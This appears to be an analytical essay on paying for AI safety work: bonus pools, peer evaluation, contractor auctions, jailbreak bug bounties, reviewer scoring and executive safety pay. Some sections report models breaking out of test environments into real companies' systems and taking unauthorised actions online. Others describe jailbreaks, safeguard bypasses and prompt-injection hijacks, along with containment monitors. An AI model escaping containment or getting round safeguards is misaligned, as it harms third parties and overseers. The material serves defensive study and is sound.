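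Glover and Xue look for the best contract when the developer's promises are only partly credible. If the promises are highly credible, the developer should reward the teams jointly and let them monitor each other. As its credibility disappears, the best contract becomes a one-round pool.

Between these extremes, the best contract may still pay the teams something when both fail. If the developer rewards a team only for doing better than the other, a success is worth most when the other team fails, which encourages the teams to take turns. Paying them when both fail can make a success worth the same whatever the other team does, as it is in our two-team pool.

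All this assumes that the teams can tell when the developer has lied about their work. But a team may honestly overrate its own investigation and punish a developer that rated it correctly. An outside reviewer who explains each rating could make such disputes less common.

### Experiments on judgement and discretion

In *Use and Design of Peer Evaluations for Bonus Allocations*, Grieder and Schuhmacher (2025) tested who should divide a pool when the manager can't see who did the work. They put 200 business students into groups of one manager and three employees for eight rounds. In each round, every employee had 40 points and could spend any even number of them on effort. Each point spent added 1.5 points to the pool and half a point to the manager's earnings. The employees could see one another's effort, but the manager saw only the group's total output.

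Each employee then proposed how to divide the pool. Only some groups allowed employees to propose a share for themselves. In half the groups, the average of the three proposals determined the bonuses. In the rest, the manager saw the proposals and could divide the pool however they liked.

| Who divides the pool | Average effort if employees can propose a share for themselves | Average effort if they can't |
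|---|---|---|
| Formula that averages the proposals | 19.6 | 27.4 |
| Manager | 19.7 | 19.7 |

Effort was about 40% higher when the formula used proposals in which employees left themselves out, which meant they couldn't change their own bonuses by distorting their proposals. Proposals to managers were also more honest when employees couldn't include themselves, but managers tended to give low contributors more, and high contributors less, than the proposals suggested.

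Managers also had a harder calculation. Suppose the fair shares of a 180-point pool are 30, 60 and 90. Honest employees who must leave themselves out will propose (0, 72, 108), (45, 0, 135) and (60, 120, 0). The formula averages these to 35, 64 and 81, which slightly favours the lowest contributor but is close to fair.

The evidence that the manager's discretion cancelled the benefit is weaker than the averages suggest, because the difference barely reaches the usual level of significance in a one-tailed test. The pool also grew with the group's effort, unlike a fixed budget.

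Grieder and Schuhmacher also review experiments showing that judgement can help. Fisher and colleagues (2005) found that it helped when the payer fixed the pool's size in advance and divided it according to the payer's own assessment of each worker. Arnold, Hannan and Tafkov (2018) found that employees put in more effort when managers could see their proposals for dividing the pool, even though employees could ask for money for themselves. Dong, Falvey and Luckraz (2019) found that workers put in more effort when a formula set their shares based on what they proposed for each other than when the shares were equal.

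Imhof and Kräkel describe a $57 million bonus pool that New York City offered its teachers from 2007 to 2010. The city divided the pool among schools by performance, but the teachers within each school shared the money equally. Goodman and Turner found no large effect on students' achievement, possibly because each teacher could rely on the others to do the work.

Discretionary bonuses may work best alongside pay that depends on results. *Inter-Firm Social Dilemmas with Agency Risk* (Cason, Friesen and Gangadharan, 2020) tested this with 184 students, who played 15 rounds of a game resembling accident prevention. In most groups, four employers each had one worker, whose effort the employer couldn't see. Workers chose an effort from 0 to 10, and the highest effort cut the chance of an accident from 90% to 13%. Each accident cost all four employers money. Some employers could pay only a fixed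 wage and a voluntary bonus, some could make the wage depend on whether their worker had an accident, and some could do both.

Workers put in significantly more effort when employers could combine a voluntary bonus with a wage that depended on the outcome than when employers could use only one of the two. If everyone had cared only about money, no employer would have paid the bonus, and adding the option to pay one would have changed nothing. An employer who promised a high wage for avoiding an accident could still lose money through other firms' accidents. A bonus let the employer wait to see what it could afford.

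Employers in this study kept any bonus money they didn't pay, so they weren't dividing a pool. They also stayed with the same worker throughout, which gave them time to earn trust. The result therefore supports adding a modest discretionary bonus on top of pay for verifiable results when the developer and the team expect to keep working together. It is less relevant to a contractor hired for a single test.

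### Who should rate safety work?

The head of product probably knows most about how carefully the product team tested a model. But in the $1 million case, the product team is competing with the safety team and the red-teaming firm for the money. The head of product may also dislike safety work that delayed a release. It would be better for this person to give evidence than to decide the ratings.

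An outside reviewer is less likely than an insider to have a favourite but will probably make more mistakes. A developer could compare the two using the two-team example. As with an imperfect test, a success is worth (d − f)·W/2 to a team, where d and f are now the chances that good and bad work get a good rating. The success is worth less if the reviewer sometimes ignores the ratings to help a favourite. Because the pool is fixed, mistaken good ratings don't raise the total bill, as they would with separate bonuses.

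Suppose the head of product has d − f = 0.9 but picks a favourite 40% of the time. The incentive is then 54% of what a perfect reviewer would provide. An outside reviewer with d − f = 0.6 and no favourites would provide 60%. If the outside reviewer's fee comes out of the $1 million, the outsider still provides the stronger incentive as long as the fee is below $100,000.

An outside reviewer may want more work from the developer, which gives it a reason to please the developer. A fixed pool helps because the developer saves no money when ratings are low, so it has less reason to press for low ratings. The reviewer's fee should not depend on the ratings it gives, and the reviewer should not be a competitor of the red-teaming firm whose work it rates.

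A safety committee can combine inside knowledge with some independence if none of its members belongs to a team in the pool. Otherwise, it may favour the safety team. Committees can be lenient too, so the developer should set the prizes in advance and ask the committee only for a ranking.

With three or more teams, the committee could also ask each team to propose how to divide the money among the others, and average the proposals by formula. This doesn't work with two teams, because each could only propose giving everything to the other. Even with three, a team might use its proposal to punish another for exposing its mistakes. Grieder and Schuhmacher's experiment didn't test this, because the employees had nothing to report about one another except effort. The committee should be able to set aside a proposal that looks like retaliation, though this brings back some of the discretion the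 formula was meant to remove.

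## Outside contractors: bids, bounties and paid evaluation

An outside firm can turn a job down, so its pay has to cover its costs, including any profit it gives up by turning away other clients. Usually only the firm knows those costs. The developer also sees little of the firm's work, often only a report or a list of flaws.

### Buying from firms that know their own costs

Suppose a developer has $120,000 to spend on outside evaluations. Four firms offer equally useful evaluations, which would cost them $20,000, $30,000, $40,000 and $60,000 to carry out. If the developer pays each firm what it asks, every firm has a reason to ask for more than its cost.

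*Budget Feasible Mechanisms* (Singer, 2010) gives a rule that removes this reason. The developer ranks the bids from lowest to highest and hires the largest group in which no bid exceeds the budget divided equally among the group's members. It pays each hired firm that equal share or the lowest rejected bid, whichever is smaller. With three firms, an equal share is $40,000, which just covers the third bid. With four, it would be $30,000, less than the third and fourth bids. The developer therefore hires three firms and pays them $40,000 each.

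A firm's bid affects whether it gets the job but not how much it is paid. If the cheapest firm bids $35,000 instead of $20,000, it still gets $40,000. If it bids $45,000, it loses the job and the $20,000 profit it would have made. The most expensive firm could get hired by bidding $35,000, but it would then receive $40,000 for work that costs it $60,000.

The lowest rejected bid matters when costs are close together. If the four firms' costs were $25,000, $28,000, $35,000 and $38,000, an equal share among three would again be $40,000. If the developer paid each winner that much, the fourth firm could bid $34,000, displace the third and make a $2,000 profit. Under Singer's rule, the price would fall to the displaced firm's $35,000, and the fourth firm would lose $3,000.

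In the first example, the developer pays $30,000 more than the three firms' combined costs of $90,000 to get honest bids. It doesn't lose an evaluation, because it couldn't have afforded the fourth firm anyway, but in other cases it does. If two firms have costs of $59,000 and $61,000, a developer that knew this could hire both for exactly $120,000. Under Singer's rule, it hires only the cheaper one, for $61,000, and leaves $59,000 unspent. It can't offer the other firm a separate deal, because firms that expected such deals would bid high and wait for them.

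Singer proves that for equally useful jobs the rule always gets at least half the value the developer could get if it knew the costs, and that no truthful rule can guarantee more. The guarantee is better when there are many contractors, each small compared with the market. For such markets, *Mechanism Design for Crowdsourcing* (2014) gives a truthful rule that secures about 63% of the best value, and shows that this is the highest possible guarantee for a truthful rule.

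If some jobs are more useful than others, the developer can rank firms by value per dollar and cap each firm's share of the budget at its share of the total value. This fails when the firms' work overlaps, because what a firm adds then depends on its place in the ranking, which depends on its bid. The firm can therefore change its own pay by bidding differently. Singer gives a more complicated, randomised rule that guarantees a fixed fraction of the best possible value as long as each extra firm adds less than the one before.

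No truthful rule works well if one firm is indispensable. Singer compares such a firm to a corkscrew among bottles of wine. The buyer must have it at any price within the budget, so the firm can demand the whole budget. A firm that hosts the test environment for all the other evaluators might be in this position.

These rules maximise the value of the work and ignore what it costs the contractors. *From Welfare to Utility* (2026) gives a truthful rule for a buyer that cares about surplus, meaning value minus cost. It hires only the most valuable firm if that firm's surplus is more than about 41% of the most the others could produce within the budget. In the first example, if each job is worth $50,000, the rule would hire only the cheapest firm, for a surplus of $30,000, although hiring three would produce $60,000. The rule protects a buyer against missing one outstanding firm, but a developer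 choosing among a few similar firms would give up a lot of surplus by using it.

None of this deals with hidden effort. A firm that gets $40,000 whatever it finds can save money by looking less carefully, and a firm that plans to do so can bid less. Bidding therefore works much better for jobs that the developer can check, such as running a fixed set of tests, than for an open-ended search for flaws.

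### Paying whoever finds the flaw

With a bounty, the developer offers a prize for finding a flaw and lets contractors decide whether to look. The developer doesn't need to know their costs and pays only when they find one.

Suppose several contractors look for the same flaw, each with C = 2, and those who find it split a $1 million prize.

| Contractors | Each one's chance of finding the flaw | Chance that someone finds it | Chance that more than one finds it | Each one's average gain, after the cost of effort |
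|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% | 0% | $250,000 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 64% | 16% | $160,000 |
| 3 | 0.347 | 72% | 28% | $120,000 |
| 10 | 0.213 | 91% | 66% | $45,000 |

The incentives are the same as when successful teams with separate tasks split a fixed budget equally. But here, finding the flaw a second time is worth nothing to the developer, which already knows about it. More contractors still help, though each new one adds less and makes the search less attractive to the rest. If each contractor had to spend $100,000 learning how the system works before it could start, a fourth would not take part.

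The table also assumes that the contractors' chances are independent. Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance that a common method of attack can't reach the flaw. If two contractors use that method, they find the flaw only about 20% of the time. If the second uses a method that covers exactly the cases the first method can't reach, they find it 25% of the time and never duplicate each other's work. A developer that can choose whom to invite should therefore look for different methods as well as skill.

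Many bounties pay only the first contractor to find a flaw. If the contractors are identical, this gives each the same average reward as splitting the prize, so it should lead to about the same effort, with more pressure to report quickly. It also ends the search early, because once someone has won the prize, the others have no financial reason to look for a second flaw.

A smaller prize for less serious flaws keeps more contractors interested but can draw them away from the serious ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets past a model's safeguards on a range of questions. It offered $10,000 to the first team to get all ten test questions answered using several different prompts. If the same work gave a team a 10% chance of the larger prize or a 40% chance of the smaller, the team would pursue the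 smaller, because its expected payout is $4,000 rather than $2,500.

Contractors may also withhold a partial finding. If reporting it now brings $5,000, but another month's work has a 30% chance of turning it into one worth $25,000, a contractor that doesn't mind risk will wait, leaving the flaw unfixed in the meantime. The developer could remove most of this temptation by letting the contractor report the partial finding now and still claim the rest of the larger prize later. Frequent increases in the prize create the same temptation, because a contractor that expects an increase has a reason to delay reporting.

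### What the companies' bounties cover

The largest prizes announced so far are for universal jailbreaks that extract dangerous biological information. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to get all five of its questions answered with one prompt. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned this into an ongoing private programme and doubled the prize to $50,000. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000 for each novel universal jailbreak, depending on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are.

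In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) also opened a public bounty for other kinds of misuse, such as hidden text on a web page that hijacks a user's AI agent. It excludes jailbreaks. A hijack must work at least half the time to qualify. This makes reports easy to check but excludes an attack that works one time in ten, which would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. Google's recent changes concern ordinary software rather than models' behaviour. According to SecurityWeek, Google has temporarily stopped taking product reports through its open-source bounty and is shifting other rewards towards complex memory-safety flaws.

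Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports in unusual detail on two tests of filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. In the first, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to win up to $15,000, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. In the second, a week-long public demonstration, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours. Four of them passed all eight levels, all in the last two days, and Anthropic judged that one of the four had a universal jailbreak.

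It paid the four winners $55,000, or about $15 per hour of work across all participants. That is very cheap for skilled work, because the other 335 people worked for nothing, presumably out of interest or for the reputation. A developer can't count on that every time, and confidentiality rules may make unpaid participants harder to attract. People who join Anthropic's ongoing programme can't publish a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it, so they gain less reputation from finding one.

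The timing matters more than the price, because the filters would have looked unbeaten if the demonstration had ended after five days. Anthropic later tested an improved version for 1,700 hours and found one high-risk flaw but no universal jailbreak. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that outside testers also found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of work before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If universal jailbreaks turned up at random, on average once every 3,700 hours, a 1,000-hour test would miss them about three times in four. This rate is only a rough guide because the systems and testers differed, but a clean result after 1,000 hours is fairly weak evidence that a system has none.

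Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. The US government learned of this and imposed export controls three days after the model's release, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone for more than two weeks. Anthropic considered the bypass minor because weaker models could do the same things. A developer that measured its safeguards only by universal jailbreaks would have had no warning of this bypass.

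Anthropic has since opened a bounty programme for cyber jailbreaks and proposed scoring each one on four criteria: how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone could use it, and how easily someone could discover it. A shared scale would let outsiders dispute a developer's rating. At present Anthropic alone decides what a biological jailbreak is worth, and it saves money when it values one low. The 2025 demonstration should have reassured participants, since Anthropic had announced prizes of $30,000 and chose to pay $25,000 more. A developer without that record could let an outside panel set the awards, or commit to paying out a fixed total.

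### Judgements with no known answer

Developers also pay people to judge a model's outputs, for instance as safe or unsafe, and use the judgements to train or evaluate the model. There is often no correct answer to check the judgements against.

A developer can check a reviewer's work by hiding a few questions with known answers among the rest. For example, a reviewer might have 100 outputs to judge. Reading them carefully takes $50 worth of the reviewer's time and gives the right answer 90% of the time, while guessing is right half the time. If the developer hides one test question and pays a bonus for a correct answer, the bonus must be at least $125 to make careful reading worthwhile. If it hides ten and pays for eight or more correct answers, a careful reviewer passes 93% of the time and a guesser 5%, so a bonus of about $57 is enough. The average payment to a careful reviewer falls from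 about $113 to $53.

The ten hidden questions produce no new judgements, though, and somebody has to establish the answers first. That is easiest in clear cases, so a reviewer could do well on the hidden questions and still be careless or biased on the difficult outputs, where the developer usually needs the most help.

Peer prediction compares reviewers with one another, so it doesn't need known answers. Simply paying them to agree doesn't work. If 90% of outputs are safe and a careful reviewer judges each one correctly 80% of the time, two careful reviewers agree on 68% of outputs, while a reviewer who always answers "safe" without reading agrees with a careful one on 74%. Even a careful reviewer who thinks an output is unsafe can expect to earn more by calling it safe, because there is a 62% chance that the other reviewer will.

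*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) compares ways round this. An earlier method, correlated agreement, rewards reviewers for giving matching answers about the same output and subtracts a penalty when their answers about different outputs match. The paper's own method, enforced agreement, fixes in advance how many times each answer may appear. If the target is 26 "unsafe" answers in 100 and a reviewer gives none, the method changes 26 randomly chosen answers to "unsafe" before it counts agreements.

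| Score | Careful, honest reviewer | Reviewer who always answers "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agreement | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Agreement on the same output minus agreement on different outputs | 0.065 | 0 |
| Enforced agreement, with 26% "unsafe" | about 0.68 | 0.615 |

Both corrected scores favour the careful reviewer, but the score in the second row can fall as low as −1. Because pay can't be negative, the developer would have to add 1 to every score before converting it to money. A careful reviewer would then earn only 6.5% more than one who read nothing. Under enforced agreement, whose scores start at zero, the careful reviewer earns about 11% more.

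A fixed bonus for passing a threshold does much better than pay in proportion to the score. If the bonus required agreement on at least 68 of 100 outputs, a careful reviewer would get it about half the time and the other reviewer less than one time in ten. But a reviewer may be able to improve the odds of passing by making the score more or less variable, even if this lowers the average score. For example, under correlated agreement, always giving the same answer can rule out the worst scores. Zhang and colleagues therefore require that honest reporting give at least as good a chance as any other strategy of reaching every possible threshold. They prove that enforced agreement meets this condition when there are two possible answers and each reviewer is more likely to give an answer if the other has also seen grounds for it. With more than two possible answers, enforced agreement can fail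 to meet the condition.

They also calculated how much money each method needs to get a given level of effort when payments can't be negative. They simulated 50 workers who each judged 50 of 500 items, using real judgements about chemical compounds to estimate how closely people's answers match. Enforced agreement with a threshold bonus needed the least money at every level of effort they tried. The advantage of threshold bonuses over proportional pay grew as the target level of effort rose, because workers who try harder produce more reliable scores.

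No workers took part, and the calculation assumes that everyone else is honest and does the work. Reviewers who all relied on the same shortcut, such as asking the same chatbot, would agree and earn the bonus without reading anything. Adding a few hidden questions that the shortcut gets wrong would be a sensible precaution.

### Evaluators who want to be hired again

An evaluation firm may lose a client that dislikes its report, even if the client never threatens to leave. If the firm expects $1 million in future profit from keeping a developer as a client, and a damaging report would lower its chance of doing so by 20 percentage points, writing that report costs the firm $200,000 in expected profit.

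Having other clients only partly solves this problem. A firm with many clients depends less on any one of them and may want a reputation for thoroughness. But its clients are mostly AI developers, and some might prefer an evaluator that is easy to satisfy. A reputation for thoroughness is worth more if regulators or the developers' customers can read the reports.

The developer can reduce the problem by committing to future work before it sees any results. If $600,000 of the expected $1 million were already under contract, the damaging report would cost the evaluator $80,000. It also helps if the people who choose the evaluator don't run the team whose model is under test. A bonus for each serious finding would help offset the evaluator's loss from a damaging report, but would also give it a reason to exaggerate.

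A publicly funded evaluator doesn't need the developer's money, but it may need the developer's cooperation to do its job well, and the developer could withdraw that too. OpenAI says the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave it more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, some of which led to changes in its products. OpenAI had set up special versions of its system for the institute to test.

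### Who pays for keeping the test contained?

A bounty pays for finding flaws in the model, and an evaluation contract pays for a report about it. Neither necessarily pays anyone to make sure the model can't do damage during the test, and successful containment produces no visible result.

The 2026 incidents at Irregular show how much can depend on contractors' work. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that the company's models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports six affected runs, all in Irregular's environment, and notes that Irregular was conducting its own investigation.

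Accounts differ on who was at fault. Fortune attributes the open internet connection to a misconfiguration by Irregular, while Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* describes a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic. Anthropic's own prompts had told the models they had no internet access. Anthropic later said it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Irregular's contract terms are not public, so it is unclear whether its pay gave it any reason to check that configuration more or less carefully.

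Paying a firm a bonus for avoiding incidents would be as wasteful as paying a bonus for an incident-free year. If a thorough check costs the firm $20,000 and lowers the chance of an escape from 2% to 1%, the bonus would have to be $2 million to make the check worthwhile. The developer could pay for the check directly for $20,000, provided it can see that the firm did it.

In its new rules for outside testers, Anthropic asks firms to verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, to have the model try to escape under close supervision, and to confirm that the task is possible, because models look for other routes when it isn't. A monitor must watch each run and stop it if the model goes outside the permitted targets. Most of these steps leave a record that the developer can inspect.

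Containment rules also cost money. If containment added $10,000 to each firm's costs in the first bidding example, the costs would be $30,000, $40,000, $50,000 and $70,000. A budget of $120,000 would then buy two evaluations instead of three, and the developer would need $150,000 to buy all three. If the developer didn't enforce the rules, firms that ignored them could underbid those that followed them, and the auction would favour the least careful firms.

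Using an independent evaluator doesn't guarantee a safe test either. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5, another of Anthropic's models, had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Before tests that need such access, Anthropic now works with the evaluator to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond its permitted scope.

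## Safety-linked pay in practice

In 2024, Microsoft began tying part of its executives' bonuses to cybersecurity after hackers working for two foreign governments broke into its systems. It publishes the formula for its chief executive's bonus, so outsiders can calculate how much of the money depends on cybersecurity.

### Microsoft's security bonus

In 2023 a Chinese group broke into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including senior US officials. In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that a Russian group had accessed its executives' email. That April a federal review board called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate" and said all the company's senior leaders should be accountable for fixing it, according to GeekWire.

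Microsoft's head of security, Charlie Bell, in *Security above all else*, announced in May that part of senior leaders' pay would depend on progress towards security plans and milestones. Brad Smith, the company's president, gave Congress the details in June. From July 2024, cybersecurity would determine one third of the individual-performance part of each senior leader's bonus. The board's compensation committee would judge the work and take an independent third party's opinion into account. (ITPro's *Microsoft was slammed for its lax cyber security practices* has a subheading that makes it a third of the whole bonus, which is too much.)

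Individual performance determines 30% of the cash bonus for Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and security accounts for a third of that, or 10% of the bonus. His target bonus for the year to June 2025 was $7.5 million. Microsoft's *2025 Proxy Statement* (2025) gives the weights and scores that determine the payments.

| Part of the bonus | Weight | Score | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue and operating income | 70% | 117% | $6.14 million |
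| Security | 10% | 140% | $1.05 million |
| Product, customers and stakeholders | 10% | 160% | $1.20 million |
| Culture | 10% | 155% | $1.16 million |
| Total | 100% | 127.4% | $9.56 million |

The security score could range from zero to 200%, so at most $1.5 million depended on it. Nadella's total pay that year was $96.4 million, mostly in stock. His stock award depended on revenue growth and shareholder returns, with no separate measure of security. His target award for the year was $50 million, and a 2% fall in its value would have cost him about as much as losing the whole security payment.

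Nadella had already taken a larger cut without any formula. Fortune (2024) reported that he asked the board to reduce his bonus for the previous year because of Microsoft's security problems, and that it fell from $10.66 million to $5.2 million. That cut was more than three times the most the new security category can pay, so a category with a 10% weight can't produce a penalty of that size, however bad the year. But nobody had promised the cut in advance, so other executives could hardly have planned around it.

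The board justifies the 140% score mostly by pointing to actions Microsoft took. The company assigned the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to its security programme, started a security partnership with European governments and helped more than 700 rural hospitals. The board also cites "quantifiable progress" in all six areas of the programme, but its explanation includes no breach count or outside assessment.

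All the scores that relied on judgement were well above target. Nadella's three ranged from 140% to 160%, and the other four named executives averaged between 140% and 157%. The revenue score, which came from a formula, was just under 96%. The higher scores could reflect excellent work or a lenient board, and Microsoft hasn't published what an executive would have had to do to score 100%.

It is unclear whether these rules still apply. Microsoft filed a new pay report in October 2026, putting Nadella's total pay at $90.6 million. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft says Stripe's Collison brings 'deep expertise in technology'*, relays a report that weak Xbox revenue reduced his cash bonus. Rediff's *How Much Is Satya Nadella Paid?* puts that bonus at $10.3 million, up from the year before. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, unless the Xbox figures instead reduced his stock award, which they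 counted toward in 2025. Neither account gives a security score or mentions whether security is still a category.

### Courses completed and breaches prevented

In August 2024 Microsoft extended the idea to all its employees. Each now has a security priority to discuss with their manager at performance reviews, generally held two or three times a year. Reviews affect bonuses, but GeekWire noted that the company did not say by how much.

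Computer Weekly's *Secure Future Initiative reveals Microsoft staff focus* summarises what Microsoft reported in April 2025. The figures measure quite different things.

| What the figure measures | What Microsoft reported | What would show an effect on security |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | 50,000 people took part in its security academy, and 99% of employees completed two required courses | Whether people made fewer mistakes afterwards |
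| Work done | 28,000 high-risk users moved to locked-down virtual desktops, and 20% of the company's own internet addresses tagged for network controls | Whether attackers got less far |
| Harm avoided | $4 billion of attempted fraud thwarted | How much the earlier methods would have stopped |

The course completion rate is the least informative of these. If Microsoft paid $1,000 for finishing the courses, 99% of employees would collect it, so the bonus would be almost the same as a pay rise.

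Sutich (2025) wrote that Nadella received a larger bonus in 2025 because Microsoft had fewer security incidents, but did not say how many. A simpler explanation for the increase is that he had asked for his 2024 bonus to be halved. Without that request, his bonus would have fallen from $10.66 million in 2024 to $9.56 million in 2025.

Even a count of breaches could mislead. Suppose attackers get in 20 times in each of two years, and the company detects 8 of the break-ins in the first year and 14 in the second. The count rises by 75%, although the company's defences are no worse and its monitoring is much better. An executive whose bonus depended on the count would have a reason to delay improvements to monitoring.

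It would also be hard to tell what the bonus achieved. According to Bell, Microsoft had removed 730,000 outdated or substandard applications and turned on stronger login checks across more than a million internal accounts for teams and projects before the bonus took effect. Any improvement is also more directly the result of the engineers' work, though the bonus may have helped persuade executives to assign them to it. At the company's median pay of about $201,000, the work of 34,000 engineers costs roughly $6.8 billion a year. The five named executives' security bonuses come to about $2.3 million at target, if security has the promised one-third share of individual performance for all of them.

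The timing of safety pay can also make it look more effective than it is. Companies tend to adopt it after a terrible year, and terrible years are usually followed by better ones. Suppose a company averages five serious incidents a year and introduces a safety bonus after a year with nine. It can expect about five the next year even if the bonus does nothing, but someone comparing the two years would credit the bonus with a 44% reduction.

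A useful study of executive safety pay would therefore follow companies with similarly bad records, only some of which changed how they pay executives. It would also need to measure harm in a way that executives can't influence by discouraging reports. Microsoft's figures include neither such a comparison nor such a measure, so they can't show whether its scheme has prevented any breaches.

### What AI companies disclose

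Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is publicly known to tie pay to safety results. Press coverage of Anthropic's share listing described its stock pay at length but mentioned no safety condition. Either company may have private arrangements, since employers rarely publish how they set individual bonuses.

Outside assessors have made little effort to find out whether AI companies tie pay to safety. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on 37 indicators, from tests for dangerous capabilities to whistleblower protection. None of the indicators covers pay, so tying bonuses to safety would not directly change a company's grade.

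The accord that leading AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 commits them to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, and the Associated Press also reported commitments on internal controls and a board committee. These could help a company measure safety work, which it would have to do before it could sensibly tie pay to that work, but none of them requires a company to change how it pays people.

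OpenAI made large payments to safety staff in August 2025, but to retain them rather than to reward safety work. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI offers one-time payouts to retain key AI talent*, reports that about 1,000 researchers and engineers in applied engineering, scaling and safety, roughly a third of the workforce, received special awards. The most sought-after researchers were due several million dollars each, and engineers a few hundred thousand on average. Sam Altman, the chief executive, attributed the awards to "movement in the market" for talent.

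The amounts depended on role and seniority, and OpenAI spread the payments over two years. An engineer with an award of $400,000 would get $50,000 a quarter. If people who leave lose the rest, which seems likely, the engineer would lose $200,000 by leaving after one year. That is a strong reason to stay, but the payments don't depend on how carefully the engineer does safety tests.

Keeping experienced safety researchers may be very valuable, but the awards didn't make safety work more attractive than scaling work, because both groups were eligible. Testing whether the awards helped retain safety staff would require comparing departures among those who received one with departures among similar staff who didn't. OpenAI has not published those numbers.

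### Moving people instead of paying them

Anthropic didn't describe any bonus when it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in 2026. Reassignment avoids part of the hidden-effort problem because a developer can see which team an engineer works on and can remove the product work that would compete for the engineer's attention.

Moving engineers to security full-time can quickly add a lot of security work. Moving 150 engineers adds as much as persuading 1,500 to spend another tenth of their time on it, and a small bonus is unlikely to persuade them while they still have launches to finish.

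But reassignment is expensive because the developer loses product work. If each engineer's usual work is worth $500,000 a year and the move lasts six months, the developer gives up $37.5 million. Reassignment makes sense for clearing an urgent backlog of known problems, but much less sense as a way to get slightly more careful work from everyone.

Anthropic's engineers could return to their old work once their team met set criteria. For those who prefer building products, this is a non-monetary reward for a measured result, and it could have the same side effects as a bonus. A team eager to return has a reason to meet only the criteria and leave other problems alone. Some of the engineers may also know less about security than the specialists they are helping.

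Anthropic hasn't reported how many weaknesses these teams fixed compared with teams that stayed where they were, or how many the specialists would have fixed alone. So the case shows that a developer can redirect a great deal of effort without paying a bonus, but not how much safety it gained for that effort.

### Bonuses for low injury counts

Factories and construction firms have long paid bonuses for going without injuries. Suppose 20 workers each get $500 if nobody on their crew reports an injury that quarter, and one of them sprains a wrist. Reporting it costs that worker $500 and the crew as a whole $10,000. Even a worker willing to give up $500 may be reluctant to report the sprain and have to explain the lost bonuses to 19 colleagues.

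In *Better OSHA Guidance Needed on Safety Incentive Programs* (2012), the US Government Accountability Office estimated that a quarter of American manufacturers had some kind of safety incentive programme. Experts told the office that rewards for low injury rates might discourage workers from reporting injuries. The office found only two studies that had examined this, and neither found an effect on reporting.

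Under-reporting is hard to study because reported injuries can fall either when a bonus makes work safer or when it discourages workers from reporting. Suppose a site has 100 injuries a year and workers report 80. After the site introduces a bonus, there are 90 injuries and workers report 45. The official count falls by 44%, while real injuries fall by 10%. One way to separate the two effects is to look at injuries that are hard to hide, such as those that require a hospital stay. If reported sprains fall by half and hospital cases hardly change, workers are probably reporting fewer of their sprains.

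A 2016 rule from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) bars employers from punishing employees for reporting injuries. In 2018, OSHA said in guidance that bonuses for low injury rates were acceptable if the employer took enough care to keep people reporting, for example by also rewarding those who point out unsafe conditions. It warned that simply telling employees to report might not be enough when they stood to lose a substantial reward.

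Injury counts can also look good in a year with a fatal disaster. Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 people, nine of them Transocean employees. In its pay report for that year, the company called 2010 its best year ever for safety by its own measures, and its executives received about two thirds of their possible safety bonus. After a public outcry, the executives gave the money to a fund for the victims' families.

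This could happen without anyone hiding anything. Companies usually calculate injury rates per 200,000 hours of work. If a company's staff work 40 million hours a year, a rate of 0.8 means 160 injuries. Eleven deaths add 0.055 to the rate, and avoiding 11 cuts and sprains elsewhere cancels the increase. Transocean's formula also included a measure of how severe incidents could have been, but the total score was still good.

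The number of slips and falls is also a poor measure of the risk of a blowout. The Deepwater Horizon had gone seven years without an injury serious enough to keep anyone off work, and company managers were aboard on the day of the explosion partly to celebrate that record. An AI developer that counts minor policy violations could make the same mistake, because they may not be a good measure of the risk that a model will escape its test environment.

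The case is evidence that a formula can reward a company for safety in the year of a disaster, but it doesn't show that the bonuses contributed to the explosion. To show that, one would have to know what the managers would have done under a different formula, or compare rigs whose managers had different bonuses.

### When a report can cost someone a job

A developer can pay teams for reporting problems instead of for having none. Adding a small reporting reward to a bonus for an incident-free year may change nothing, because a team that hides an incident still gets the bonus unless the developer finds out, as with a deferred bonus. If the bonus is $100,000 and the chance of discovery is 30%, hiding an incident is worth $70,000 on average, so the reward for reporting it has to be at least that much.

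With the $100,000 bonus gone, even $20,000 is enough to make reporting worthwhile. The developer then has to keep teams from causing small incidents just to report them, perhaps by paying only for incidents that reveal something new. It should also expect reports to increase at first, and must not treat that as a sign of failure.

For many people, keeping their job matters more than any bonus. If an OpenAI employee thinks that reporting a problem adds five percentage points to the chance of dismissal, and dismissal would cost two years of the company's average stock pay, or about $3 million, the report has an expected cost of $150,000. A $25,000 reward is far too small to cover that. If the employee were protected well enough to believe the added risk was only half a percentage point, the expected cost would fall to $15,000, which the same reward would cover.

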